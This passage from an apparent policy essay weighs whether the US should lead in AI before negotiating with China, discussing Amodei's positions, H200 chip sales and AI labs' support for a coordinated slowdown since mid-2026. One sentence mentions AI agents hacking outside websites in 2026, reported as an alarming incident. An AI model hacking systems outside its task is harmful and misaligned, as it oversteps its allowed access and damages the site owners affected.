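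The results so far are also disappointing for people who want to lead first and negotiate later, because the American lead in models apparently did not grow between early 2025 and late 2026. Amodei can reply that Washington never properly tried his policy, because it left loopholes and then allowed the sale of H200 chips to China. The American advantage in hardware has lasted better. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, and that it was "probably many years behind".

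Another risk of waiting is that the United States might race ahead and then discover that it cannot safely go further. It would then need China's cooperation urgently, after telling Beijing for years that it meant to win. The new evidence of danger might persuade Chinese leaders, but they might also suspect the Americans of using it as an excuse to freeze the race while ahead. Developers who expect to need an agreement eventually should avoid making that suspicion more believable.

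### Support for pacing since mid-2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed work on a coordinated slowdown since the summer of 2026. This largely answers the complaint that they were not looking for a way out of the race. It would be unfair to hold their earlier silence against them forever, especially since changing course in public invites accusations that they were wrong.

Amodei also has a reason for the delay, since he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to be useful. That is a reasonable argument about when to slow down, but negotiations have to start well before a slowdown does. Someone who expected powerful AI by 2027 had good reason to start work on an agreement in early 2025, even if the slowdown itself was meant to come later.

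This looks easier in hindsight than it was. Before AI agents hacked outside websites in 2026, American negotiators would have had few alarming incidents to show their Chinese counterparts, and might have met the same indifference as in 2024. But they could have used the time to work out inspection methods, which they could do without either side being frightened. Engineers were still at an early stage of that work in late 2026.

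Recent support for pacing cannot undo whatever harm the earlier advocacy did, and some of that advocacy has continued. In his November essay, Amodei asked for coordination with China and also backed three bills to restrain China. He was much more specific about the restraints than about what the United States should offer in return for a freeze.
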